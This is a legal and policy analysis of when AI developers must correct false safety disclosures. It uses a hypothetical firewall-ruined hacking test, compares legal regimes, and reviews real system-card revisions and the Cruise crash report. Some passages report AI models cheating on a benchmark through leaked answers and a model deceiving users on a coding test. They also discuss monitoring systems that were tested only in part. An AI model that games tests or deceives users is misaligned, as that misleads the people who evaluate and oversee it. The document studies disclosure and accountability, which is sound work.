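A developer can create a duty for itself, however. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It draws on both the EU code and SB 53, and commits the developer to monitoring a model after release, partly to identify "any necessary updates to model reports". A large developer that published those words as its California framework would have to comply with them, which would bring a European duty into state law. But including them is voluntary,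 and a cautious lawyer might delete the sentence to avoid the risk. New York's oversight office could close the gap more directly by regulation.

None of the three laws provides that a correction cures a violation. If publishing the zero on March 3 was honest and reasonable, there was no violation. If it was careless, the violation was complete that day, and a correction can affect only the size of the penalty, which depends on severity. Wexcombe therefore gets little legal benefit from correcting the card on April 11. Under these laws, the best reason to correct it is to avoid repeating the figure later.

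### Whether leaving a falsehood online counts as making it

The state laws forbid a developer to "make" a false statement. On April 11, Wexcombe knows that the zero is wrong, but the card is still on its website, where customers and officials read it. An attorney general might argue that the company makes the statement again each day it leaves the card up.

That argument would probably fail. The good-faith exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable", and the past tense suggests that what matters is what Wexcombe knew on March 3. California's false advertising law, which is in the same code as SB 53, forbids businesses to "make or disseminate" untrue statements, whereas SB 53 uses only "make".

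Courts have reached similar results in defamation cases, where the time limit for suing starts when the defendant publishes. In *Firth v. State* (2002), New York's highest court held that a report on a government website counted as published once, however many people read it later, and that an unrelated change elsewhere on the site didn't restart the time limit. In *Yeager v. Bowlin* (2012), a federal appeals court applying California law held that a statement on a website is republished only if the site's owner substantively changes it or directs it to a new audience. The Securities and Exchange Commission similarly said in its 2008 guidance on company websites that an old statement doesn't become a new one merely because investors can still find it, though it advised companies to date such material and keep it apart from current information.

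These authorities don't fit the case perfectly. The defamation rule exists to spare publishers endless lawsuits over one old page, and it wasn't designed to protect someone who has since learned that the page is false. A judge worried about public safety might give it little weight. Still, holding Wexcombe liable for doing nothing would mean treating silence as a statement, and New York's legislature deleted "omissions" from its version of the rule.

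Wexcombe could easily make the statement again. Besides repeating the zero to the regulator in June, it could include the figure in a quarterly summary or cite it as a baseline in the next model's card. Sending the March card to a new government customer might also count as a new statement. So might fixing only the virology typo and reissuing the card under a new date, because the state could then argue that Wexcombe had reasserted everything else in it. In each case the company could hardly claim good faith.

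California's false advertising law may be the better tool if Wexcombe simply leaves an inaccurate card up. The law covers anyone who disseminates a statement they know, or with reasonable care should know, is untrue, and it has no 50-casualty threshold. The statement must be connected to selling something, so the state would have to show that the card helped Wexcombe sell access to its model.

### When Europe requires an update

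The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for calling the model's risks acceptable "has been materially undermined" (Measure 7.6). The duty to update therefore depends on how an error affects the conclusion. Wexcombe needn't update its report if it swaps two digits in an exam score and the true score leads to the same safeguards, but it must if the cyber risk rating depends on a test that a firewall ruined.

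The code's examples of sufficient grounds include a change in the model's abilities, its tools or how people use it, developments that cast doubt on the risk assessment, and a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model. The old firewall fault plainly meets the general test. A lawyer for Wexcombe might object that it is hardly a "development", but that shouldn't matter, because these are only examples.

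Several time limits then apply.

- After becoming aware of the grounds, the developer should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time".
- If the developer is deliberately changing the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change.
- For its most capable models on the market, it must send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities, behavioral tendencies and tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer under the code.
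- The AI Office must have access within five business days of a "confirmed" update.
- The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay.

Wexcombe largely controls when the five-day limit begins, because an update counts as confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Between April 10 and that approval, the only limit on the delay is that it must be "reasonable". The work also takes longer than editing a card, because grounds for an update also trigger a full risk assessment under Measure 1.2 of the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy. In that assessment, the developer identifies and analyzes the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they aren't. Wexcombe can reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that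 are still sound, but it could reasonably need some weeks, and an honest company might want to send the AI Office a short warning first.

The periodic deadlines would help if Wexcombe ignored its engineer. Wexcombe plans to add a search tool in June. If the tool materially weakens the case for the model's safety, the company must reassess the risks before releasing the tool, and somebody might well rerun the hacking test then. If the model went on the European market on March 3 and is among Wexcombe's most capable, the six-month report would be due around September 3, five days before the outside researcher's paper appears.

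The code requires signatories to publish summarized reports and updates only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so some corrections could go to the AI Office but not to the public. The code also has no provision excusing the original inaccuracy once a signatory submits an update, and the accompanying changelog will give the regulator a written account of what was wrong.

### The nuclear rule

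The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) treats accuracy and notification as separate duties. It first requires that information a licensee or applicant gives the agency, and records the law requires it to keep, be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Unlike the state AI laws, the regulation has no good-faith exception, so an honest mistake can violate it.

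Under the second duty, a company must notify the agency within two working days of identifying information that has a significant implication for public health and safety or for security. A company violates this duty only if it has itself identified the information as significant, and the duty doesn't apply where another reporting rule already covers the information. If Wexcombe ran a reactor and its engineers concluded on April 10 that a wrong test result had seriously understated a danger, the company would have to notify the agency within two working days, even if it had not finished its investigation.

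The agency's Enforcement Policy, which guides the staff but does not bind the Commission, covers how a correction affects enforcement. The draft attached to Chairman Wright's vote on *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy* contains a detailed section on inaccurate information. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) that the Commission approved the revisions. They took effect on February 27, 2026, and the notice of the new policy, NRC (2026), lists no change to the section on inaccurate information.

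The policy works roughly as follows.

1. If the company promptly finds and corrects an error before the agency relies on the information or questions it, the agency generally takes no action over the original error.
2. If the error comes to light after the agency has relied on the information or questioned it, the agency normally takes some action, even though the company has corrected the error.
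3. If the statement was accurate when made and became wrong because of new information or better technology, a citation is normally inappropriate, provided that the company corrected the statement when the new information or technology arrived.
4. If the company fails to correct something that it has not identified as significant, this is normally not a separate violation, but it can make the original one more serious.
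5. If the company recognizes that the uncorrected information is significant, the agency may cite it a second time for staying silent.

In a serious case, where the silence casts doubt on whether the company can be trusted at all, the Commission can modify, suspend or revoke its license. The staff also consider how easy the error was to detect and who found it. Any fine is then calculated separately.

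It matters so much whether the agency has already relied on an error because correcting it late also means undoing the decision based on it. The policy partly allows for this by letting the agency reopen a closed enforcement action if someone supplied inaccurate information that would have been material to that action.

A company can avoid the notification duty's two-day deadline by never deciding whether an error is significant, because the deadline applies only to errors it has "identified" as significant. The policy partly addresses this weakness by treating an innocent error more severely if the company had "clear opportunities to identify" it. The message Wexcombe's team received in February, in which an evaluator said a zero looked wrong, would be a good example of such an opportunity.

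### Amended tax returns

American taxpayers who correct a careless return before the tax authority contacts them can avoid the usual penalty, which is generally 20 percent of the underpaid tax. Treasury regulations treat the extra tax shown on a "qualified amended return" as though it had been on the original, so there is no underpayment to penalize.

A company that carelessly underpays its taxes by $10 million owes that amount plus interest if it amends its return in time. If it waits until the Internal Revenue Service contacts it about examining the return, it owes another $2 million. The deadline can come earlier, for instance when the agency first contacts the promoter of a tax shelter that the company used.

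The tax code contains no general requirement to amend an inaccurate return, though Treasury regulations say that a taxpayer who discovers certain errors "should" do so. The Supreme Court observed in *Badaracco v. Commissioner* (1984) that the code does not even explicitly provide for amended returns, which exist through administrative practice.

In that case, two partners in an electrical contracting business had filed fraudulent returns for 1965 to 1969. After grand juries subpoenaed the business's records, they filed honest amended returns in 1971 and paid the missing tax. The government normally has three years to assess more tax, but no time limit applies to a fraudulent return. When the government demanded fraud penalties in 1977, the partners argued that their honest returns had started the three-year period.

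The Court disagreed, because the fraud was complete when the partners filed the original returns. It also endorsed the reasoning in earlier decisions that fraud would carry little risk under a different rule, since a taxpayer could wait to see whether anyone investigated and then pay only the tax originally due. The partners had a reasonable argument that the result discourages people from admitting fraud, but the Court left that problem to Congress.

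The regulations on qualified amended returns make the same distinction. A correction can eliminate the penalty for carelessness but not the penalty for fraud, because the regulations exclude any amount that relates to a fraudulent position on the original return. The fraud penalty is 75 percent, so if the company in the example had underpaid deliberately, it would owe $7.5 million on top of the tax, however quickly it corrected the return.

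### Statements to investors

Securities law distinguishes correcting from updating more sharply than any of the other regimes. If a company makes a factual statement it believes and later learns that the statement was false when it was made, courts generally require the company to correct it within a reasonable time. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court described this duty but refused to recognize a duty to update a prediction that later events had made inaccurate.

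In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), shareholders argued that Abbott, a maker of drugs and medical tests, should have amended its annual report after the Food and Drug Administration sent it a letter threatening action over quality problems. Abbott had filed the report on March 9, 1999, and the letter was sent on March 17. The court held that Abbott had nothing to correct, because a later letter could not make the report false. Companies must report to investors periodically, but they can usually stay silent between reports.

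Other courts are more willing to require updates. In *In re Time Warner* (1993), a different appeals court held that a company that had publicized its search for business partners might have to disclose that it was considering another way to raise money, because its earlier statements could have become misleading. *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990) took a middle position, under which a company may have to say more if its statement was accurate when made but clearly invited people to rely on it into the future. A chemistry score in a system card probably doesn't invite that reliance, because it is dated and tied to one version of a model, but a claim such as "Our safeguards prevent dangerous misuse" might.

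The firewall error is the easier kind of case, because the zero was already false on March 3. If Wexcombe's investors had relied on that figure, the company would have to correct it after April 10. A state court might read the same duty into the state AI laws. The main obstacle is that those laws lack a clause found in Rule 10b-5, the federal securities rule behind these cases, that forbids omitting facts needed to keep earlier statements from misleading people.

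### Retracting false testimony

Ordinarily, a witness who lies under oath commits perjury at once. In *United States v. Norris* (1937), a witness lied to a Senate committee and admitted it later in the hearings. The Supreme Court held that the admission was not a defense.

In 1970 Congress made a narrow exception for federal court and grand jury proceedings, now 18 U.S.C. 1623(d). A witness who admits a lie in the same continuous proceeding can't be prosecuted under that section if the lie has not yet substantially affected the proceeding "or" it has not become clear that the lie will be exposed. Most appeals courts read "or" as "and", following the reasoning of *United States v. Moore* (1979). Otherwise, a witness could wait until exposure was certain and still avoid prosecution, as long as the lie hadn't yet substantially affected the proceeding. In *United States v. Smith* (1994), the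 Eighth Circuit applied the text as written and required only one condition.

Prosecutors can also sometimes avoid the retraction defense by charging the same lie under the older perjury statute, which has no such defense. The Third Circuit allowed this in *United States v. Sherman* (1998).

### The firewall error under each rule

Suppose that Wexcombe was careless in March because it skipped the two-day check, and that the zero was material and the kind of figure each regime regulates. The regulator relied on the zero on May 2 and first contacted Wexcombe on June 1. The table shows the likely result of an honest correction on each of three dates.

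| Regime | Must Wexcombe correct? | April 11 | May 20 | June 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | No express duty | Violation stands, perhaps with a lower penalty | Same | Same, with less reason for leniency |
| EU code | Yes, if the case for acceptable risk is materially weaker | On time | Arguable | Probably late |
| Nuclear | Yes, within two working days if it has identified the error as significant | Generally no action | Some action, perhaps with a second citation for silence | Same, and probably more severe |
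| Tax | No general duty | No penalty | No penalty | 20 percent penalty |
| Securities | Yes, within a reasonable time | Probably no liability | Possible liability to investors who traded during the delay | More such investors |

The nuclear and tax rules differ most on May 20. By then the nuclear regulator has relied on the figure, and Wexcombe has lost its best chance of avoiding enforcement. A taxpayer in the same position is still safe because the tax authority hasn't contacted them. The rules probably differ because the harms do. Paying tax late with interest leaves the government roughly where it should have been, whereas a regulator that relies on a false safety figure may leave people in danger in the meantime. Closing an inquiry into a model's hacking ability because of a false zero is more like the nuclear case.

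The tax rule does have one practical advantage, because a taxpayer knows whether the agency has been in touch. Under the nuclear rule, Wexcombe can't be sure that a correction will still protect it, because it may not know that an official closed a file on May 2. That uncertainty gives an honest company a good reason to hurry, but it could also lead a nervous one to assume that it is already too late. The tax rule's weakness is that a company that expects no contact for a year can wait eleven months at little risk.

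If Wexcombe had instead been careful in March, the state AI laws would treat it most favorably, because it would have committed no violation and would have no express duty to correct the card. Under the nuclear rule, the figure would still be inaccurate, and correcting it before anyone relied on it would still matter.

The order changes again if the head of safety knew in March that the zero was false. Correcting it on April 11 would not remove the violation of the state AI laws, and a taxpayer who corrected a fraudulent return would still owe the fraud penalty. Investors who bought shares at an inflated price before the correction could still sue. But if the head of safety had told the same lie as a witness in a federal lawsuit, admitting it on April 11 would bar prosecution under section 1623 if the testimony had not affected the case and nobody was about to expose the lie. If the judge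 relied on the testimony in a ruling on May 2 and the case continued, an admission on May 20 would probably be too late in most of the country, but not in the Eighth Circuit.

Only the perjury rule excuses a deliberate lie. Congress was probably willing to give up a prosecution in exchange for the truth because a court still hearing the case badly needs it and can use it immediately. A regulator with an open inquiry is in much the same position until it relies on the false report.

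## How AI developers revise their published reports

The state AI laws don't require developers to correct a system card, but some developers do so anyway. Anthropic probably keeps the most detailed public record of its corrections, in a dated changelog at the front of its system cards. Some entries record typo fixes and others record changes to the company's safety claims, and it isn't always easy to tell them apart.

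Four Anthropic documents from 2026 show the range of revisions: the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, the *System Card* for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the *Alignment Risk Update* on whether Mythos Preview might take harmful actions on its own, and the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model.

| Revision | Kind | Could it be material? |
|---|---|---|
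| Opus 4.6: score on an image-reasoning test cut from 70.7% to 70.6% | Correction | No |
| Opus 4.6: three scores cut after better detection of cheating | Correction | Probably not |
| Opus 4.6: one word added to a safety commitment | Correction of a misquotation | Possibly |
| Mythos Preview: quotation removed because a different model had produced it | Correction | Probably not |
| Mythos Preview: findings of an outside group revised | Unclear | Unclear |
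| Mythos Preview: claim about testing of the monitoring system narrowed | Correction | Possibly |
| Fable 5: description of a safeguard rewritten after the safeguard changed | Update | Possibly |
| Fable 5: alignment risk in the summary changed from "low" to "very low" | Correction | Possibly |

The entries about cheating are the most informative. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's best score for a single agent from 83.97 to 83.73 percent, and its score for a team of agents from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each score fell by three answers, but Anthropic used a different method for each correction. For the single agent, it marked three suspect answers wrong. For the team, it found 11 suspect answers, reran those questions with the leaked solutions blocked, and gave credit for the eight that the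 agents still got right. If it had marked all 11 wrong, the team would have scored about 85.9 percent. Both methods are defensible, and readers can compare them only because Anthropic described them.

Anthropic first wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it had promised a sabotage risk report for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Within days it changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that it was matching the wording of the original promise in the Opus 4.5 card. Anyone can check that explanation against the older card. The change could still matter because small, cheap models tend to overtake the best models of a year or two before. Such a model might be more capable than Opus 4.5 without being a frontier model, and then only the uncorrected wording would require a report.

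Three days after publishing its risk update, Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed (deliberately attacked to find weaknesses) one key component of a monitoring system rather than the full system. Someone relying on the first version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The original claim resembles Wexcombe's mistake about its filter, which screened only part of the traffic.

Anthropic gives both the old and new figures when a score changes by a tenth of a point, but it is sometimes vaguer about changes that could matter more. The Mythos Preview changelog records only that Anthropic corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. The entry leaves unclear whether Anthropic was correcting its own misreporting or updating the findings because Eleos had revised them.

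### METR's two reviews

In February 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's activities as a whole rather than one model. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the section on whether AI could automate research and development. METR published two versions of its review and told readers to use the first.

Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. But five had initially given answers suggesting that it might. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the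 question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

METR began its review on March 6 and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25. On April 27 it delivered both versions. The original covers the report as it stood that day, while the updated one, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, takes into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR removed two criticisms from the second version:

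- Anthropic had miscounted the missing answer. METR classed this as a significant issue, meaning that it created real uncertainty about part of the argument without changing the main conclusion.
- The survey had asked about the model with "modest" improvements to the software around it, and Anthropic had left out "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR classed this as minor.

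METR reached the same overall judgment in both. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests. It thought the survey was weak, partly because the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance". An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

METR recommends the original review because it assesses the report as METR received it. The original is also preferable because someone who read only the updated version would conclude that Anthropic had presented the survey accurately from the start. In that version, METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but only because it assumed that Anthropic would fix the problem METR had found. In March, METR had likewise reviewed two drafts of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and recommended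 its review of the first (METR, 2026).

A developer can easily fix an error in one document and leave it in another. Correcting the Risk Report alone would not have been enough, because the Opus 4.6 system card also reports that none of the 16 participants thought the model could do the job.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

In its next Risk Report, published on August 14, Anthropic raised its assessment of the current risk from misaligned models. Separately, it revised a rating from February that it now considered wrong.

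In the first change, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of these incidents. Anthropic also said that its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating, but that it had become less certain. It gave the same explanation in a later system card. The change was an update, since the new rating covered newer models and didn't imply that the February rating had been false.

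Anthropic rated this kind of risk "very low" in February, "low" in the summary of its June 9 system card, "very low" after correcting that summary on June 25, and "low" again in August. The ratings are confusing on their own because the June correction made the summary match the card's detailed section, while the August change reflected a new judgment.

The second change concerned biological weapons. Anthropic runs automated filters, called classifiers, that are supposed to block help with making them. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, the filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that might have revealed the problem. Outside vendors vetted the contractors,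 and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out people seeking to make known chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic then had a model search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that it made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

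Anthropic also revised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* places this change in the chemical and biological weapons part of the company's report. It presumably applies to known weapons, because Anthropic had already rated the risk from novel ones as low. The change was a correction, since the filters were already off when Anthropic published the February rating.

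It's less clear whether the disclosure about contractors contradicted anything Anthropic had said before. The February report never mentioned them, and Anthropic now says it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". But the report listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the company's protections. In another document, Anthropic said it examined such users' organizational legitimacy, security practices and compliance with its policies. Anthropic had not vetted the contractors, who used the models without filters.

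Anthropic's sentence about vetting was at least a half-truth, because an ordinary reader would have inferred that nobody could use the models unfiltered without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could reply that the sentence was literally true because it was about customers it had exempted, not contractors whose traffic carried an internal flag. The August report therefore supplied facts that Anthropic had never published and corrected a rating that had been made without them. The Next Web doesn't mention any retraction of the sentence.

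The Next Web's account doesn't suggest that Anthropic knew about the gap in February, and not knowing would help it under the good-faith exception. It is harder to say whether overlooking 50,000 people for nine months was reasonable. What Anthropic knew after it closed the gap in April may matter too. Its June card described the biological filters as "deployed with all recent frontier models", which was accurate about the models but not about all their past traffic. If Anthropic discovered the gap in April, it already knew this when it published the card, but if it discovered the extent of the gap only in July, the wording looks like an honest mistake.

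Even a correct rating can be hard to test because, as Mowshowitz points out, no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". In February, Anthropic summarized all four of its main risks as "low", although it had rated three of them "very low". Moving one of those three to "low" therefore changed neither the summary nor the company's conclusion that the benefits of its work outweighed the risks.

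Developers can also change their definitions. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but by August it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give such groups significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz considers the new definition a reasonable description of the main danger but worries that it is too narrow. A regulator that saw only "below threshold" in two successive reports would miss the change.

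Sometimes Anthropic publishes a criticism instead of revising the text. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review a draft of the August report. The model judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report, saying that with more time it would have addressed some of them in more detail. Readers would have been better off with a corrected section, but they can at least see the disagreement, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had quietly softened the text.

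### Other developers

The other large developers leave less of a record of their revisions, judging mostly by documents from 2025. OpenAI often adds a new document rather than revising the old one. For example, when it released a coding version of GPT-5 in September 2025, it published a dated addendum to the GPT-5 system card. This preserves the original text and works well for updates, but less well for corrections, because someone who opens the original may never see the addendum.

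OpenAI also publicly corrected a safety figure in August 2025. A chart in its GPT-5 launch presentation showed the model deceiving users in 50 percent of cases on a coding test, but the correct figure, given in the accompanying blog post, was 16.5 percent. Sam Altman acknowledged the mistake the same day.

Google's model cards in 2025 gave the date of the latest update, as did xAI's card for Grok 4. Readers can infer from this date that something may have changed, but not what or why. Meta published the cards for its open Llama models on GitHub, a code-sharing platform that automatically dates every change and keeps the old version. Readers can compare any two versions line by line, even if Meta hasn't explained the difference. If Meta published a report only as a PDF, it would have to keep such a record itself.

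At least one AI developer has quietly edited a system card after publishing it. In February 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 stated that the model was not a frontier model. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI removed the sentence within hours, and linked to the old copy. Developers have also quietly changed their policies. In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had taken down a list of commitments it had made to the Biden administration. A month later, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI's list of changes to its Preparedness Framework omitted the removal of a requirement to test fine-tuned models.

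There appears to be no documented case of any of the five companies silently changing a published safety result. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because people can notice a silent change only if someone saved the old copy. An early copy of Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (2026), which includes changes up to February 10, is still online at a separate address, but the changelog in the March version doesn't link to it.

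### What a regulator would need

A regulator can compare two versions of a report to see what changed, but it also needs to know what the developer knew, and when, to tell an honest correction from a dishonest rewrite.

A dated log would show when the developer made each change, and the old text would show how large the change was. The developer should also state the cause, so that readers can tell a correction from an update, which they can't do from the entry about Eleos. Developers have the most reason to omit the date they discovered an error, because from then on they can't claim that they didn't know. For Anthropic's contractor traffic, that date would settle whether the June card was careless or merely incomplete. The developer should also list the ratings, releases and other decisions that relied on the error, and any other documents that repeated it.

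The EU code's changelog covers how and why a Model Report changed, but a developer could comply without saying when it discovered an error or which decisions the error affected.

The burden would be small. On April 11, Wexcombe could have written: "We have changed the result of the network test from 0 successes in 20 attempts to 11. A misconfigured firewall had blocked every attempt. An engineer discovered this on April 10. We have withdrawn our 'very low' rating for cyber risk, which relied on the old result, while we reassess the model. We have told the regulator."

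## Deliberate falsehood and concealment as crimes

The state AI laws carry only civil penalties, even for a developer that lies on purpose. Prosecutors who charge people with lying to regulators mostly use three federal statutes, all of which predate system cards. A conviction under these statutes can lead to prison, but none of them punishes an honest mistake.

### Three federal statutes

| Statute | Conduct | State of mind | Longest prison term |
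|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001, false statements | Making a materially false statement in a federal matter, or concealing a material fact by a trick, scheme or device | Knowing and willful | 5 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1505, obstruction of agency proceedings | Obstructing or trying to obstruct a pending federal agency proceeding | Corrupt, which means having an improper purpose | 5 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1519, falsifying records | Falsifying, hiding or destroying a record, or making a false entry in one | Knowing, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years |

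Section 1001 applies to unsworn statements and to statements that no law required. The statute raises the maximum prison sentence to eight years in terrorism cases (*18 U.S. Code § 1001*). Prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and, in most courts, knew that making it was unlawful. The defense firm Burnham & Gorokhov stresses in its guide, *18 USC Section 1001 False Statements*, that an honest mistake isn't enough.

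Carelessness isn't enough either. If Wexcombe had sent its March card to a federal agency, skipping the two-day check of the firewall would not have been a crime. But courts treat "willful blindness" as knowledge if a person believed that a fact was probably true and took deliberate steps not to confirm it. Telling the engineer on April 10 to write nothing down and not to rerun the test might qualify.

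Half-truths are harder to prosecute than lies. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man who had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans said he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The Supreme Court held that a related statute, on false statements to lenders and bank regulators, doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true. Section 1001 has its concealment provision for such cases, but courts generally require prosecutors to show the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the missing fact.

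In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court threw out a senior federal official's convictions for concealment because it found no legal duty to disclose what he had left out. David Safavian had asked his agency's ethics officers whether he could join a lobbyist on a golf trip, but didn't tell them that the lobbyist was interested in the agency's property. The court rejected prosecutors' argument that once he had begun to speak, he had to disclose everything relevant.

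For an AI developer, a duty to disclose could come from a federal form or regulation, or from an agency's direct question. If Wexcombe voluntarily briefed federal officials and described only the outside firm that had found nothing, *Safavian* would give it a decent defense, but not if it told them that nobody had bypassed its safeguards.

Carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, within five working days, but General Motors (GM) hid a deadly fault in its ignition switches for much longer. In 2015 the Justice Department charged GM with a scheme to conceal material facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud, and the company agreed to pay $900 million.

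Section 1505 requires a pending proceeding, such as an open investigation. Congress has defined "corruptly" to include withholding information for an improper purpose, so the section covers some conduct that might not count as a false statement. Section 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's auditor shredded documents, doesn't require a proceeding. It covers anyone who falsifies a record in "contemplation" of a federal matter. If a Wexcombe manager altered the test logs on May 30 because a federal inquiry seemed likely, the crime would be complete two days before the regulator's letter arrived.

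Prosecutors can charge the company, the people involved, or both. A company is usually liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Its maximum fine is normally $500,000 for each felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is higher. A manager who has an employee file a report the manager knows is false can be as guilty as if the manager had filed it, even if the employee is innocent because they believed the report.

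### What a later correction changes

Section 1001 has no retraction defense like the one Congress gave some witnesses who commit perjury. The crime is complete when the speaker makes the statement, and in *United States v. Sebaggala* (2001) a federal appeals court held that correcting it afterwards gives no safe harbor. The obstruction statutes are no more lenient, since section 1505 covers failed attempts and section 1519 requires intent to obstruct but not actual obstruction.

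A correction still matters in practice because prosecutors have to prove what the speaker knew at the time. Suppose Wexcombe sends a federal agency the zero on June 15 and corrects it the next morning, explaining that the person who wrote the letter hadn't heard about the firewall. A jury could easily believe that. The same explanation would be much harder to believe if Wexcombe corrected the figure in September, the day after an outside researcher published the true result.

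Prosecutors can also choose whether to charge anyone, and their leniency policies favor prompt disclosure. They normally have five years from the date of the statement to bring charges.

### Reports that go only to a state

Section 1001 applies only to matters within the jurisdiction of the federal government. In *United States v. Facchini* (1989), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the section didn't cover lies to Oregon's unemployment office, even though federal money helped pay to run the program. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), by contrast, the section did cover invented test readings that a water plant operator in Oklahoma gave to state officials, because those officials were enforcing a federal drinking water law on behalf of the Environmental Protection Agency, which kept its own power to act.

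California's SB 53 resembles the Oregon program more than the Oklahoma one, because the state isn't enforcing a federal law. A false quarterly summary sent only to Cal OES, California's emergency office, is therefore probably not a federal crime. Merely publishing a false system card isn't a federal crime either, though using it in a scheme to cheat customers or investors could be wire fraud.

The same document can become a federal matter if the developer also gives it to a federal agency, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with developers. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a designated federal reporting rule in place of its own incident reports, and a report filed under that rule would plainly be a federal matter. State officials can also pass incident reports to the federal government. Section 1001 fits that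 case less well because the developer made its statement to the state, but section 1519 might apply if the developer falsified the report with a federal investigation in mind.

Filing a false document can also be a state crime. In New York, knowingly filing one with a public office is a felony with a maximum of four years in prison if the filer intends to defraud the state. California's version carries up to three years. Both laws apply to a false "instrument", and it isn't certain that a summary of AI risk is one. However, a California appeals court applied California's law to a fishing boat's activity records in *People v. Powers* (2004).

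A state agency that issues permits may not need criminal law at all, as Cruise discovered.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, is the closest precedent for an AI developer that files a false incident report. An AI system drove its cars, the company had to report serious crashes within a day, and the people who wrote the reports relied on engineers to tell them what the system had done.

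On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what its staff had known and told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with one of its California regulators. It allows an unusually exact timeline of October 3:

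- 3:45 a.m.: a Cruise director tells colleagues in an internal chat channel that the car moved again after the collision, and that he believes the woman was underneath. The channel has 77 members.
- 6:00 a.m.: more than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging.
- 6:28 a.m.: staff receive a 45-second video of the whole event. Earlier clips ended before the dragging.
- 9:05 a.m.: employees prepare to brief NHTSA. Their notes call the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".
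- 10:30 a.m.: they try to show NHTSA the video, but it keeps freezing. Nobody mentions the dragging.
- 11:30 a.m.: much the same happens at a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).
- 1:40 p.m.: Cruise sends NHTSA the full video.
- 2:37 p.m.: Cruise files its written one-day report, which describes the first impact and omits the dragging.

NHTSA asked on its form for a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so leaving out the dragging made the report incomplete. A paralegal who said he knew nothing about the dragging wrote the draft and sent it to several reviewers, including two lawyers who had been in the NHTSA meeting. The reviewers made small changes, such as changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, and nobody discussed adding the dragging.

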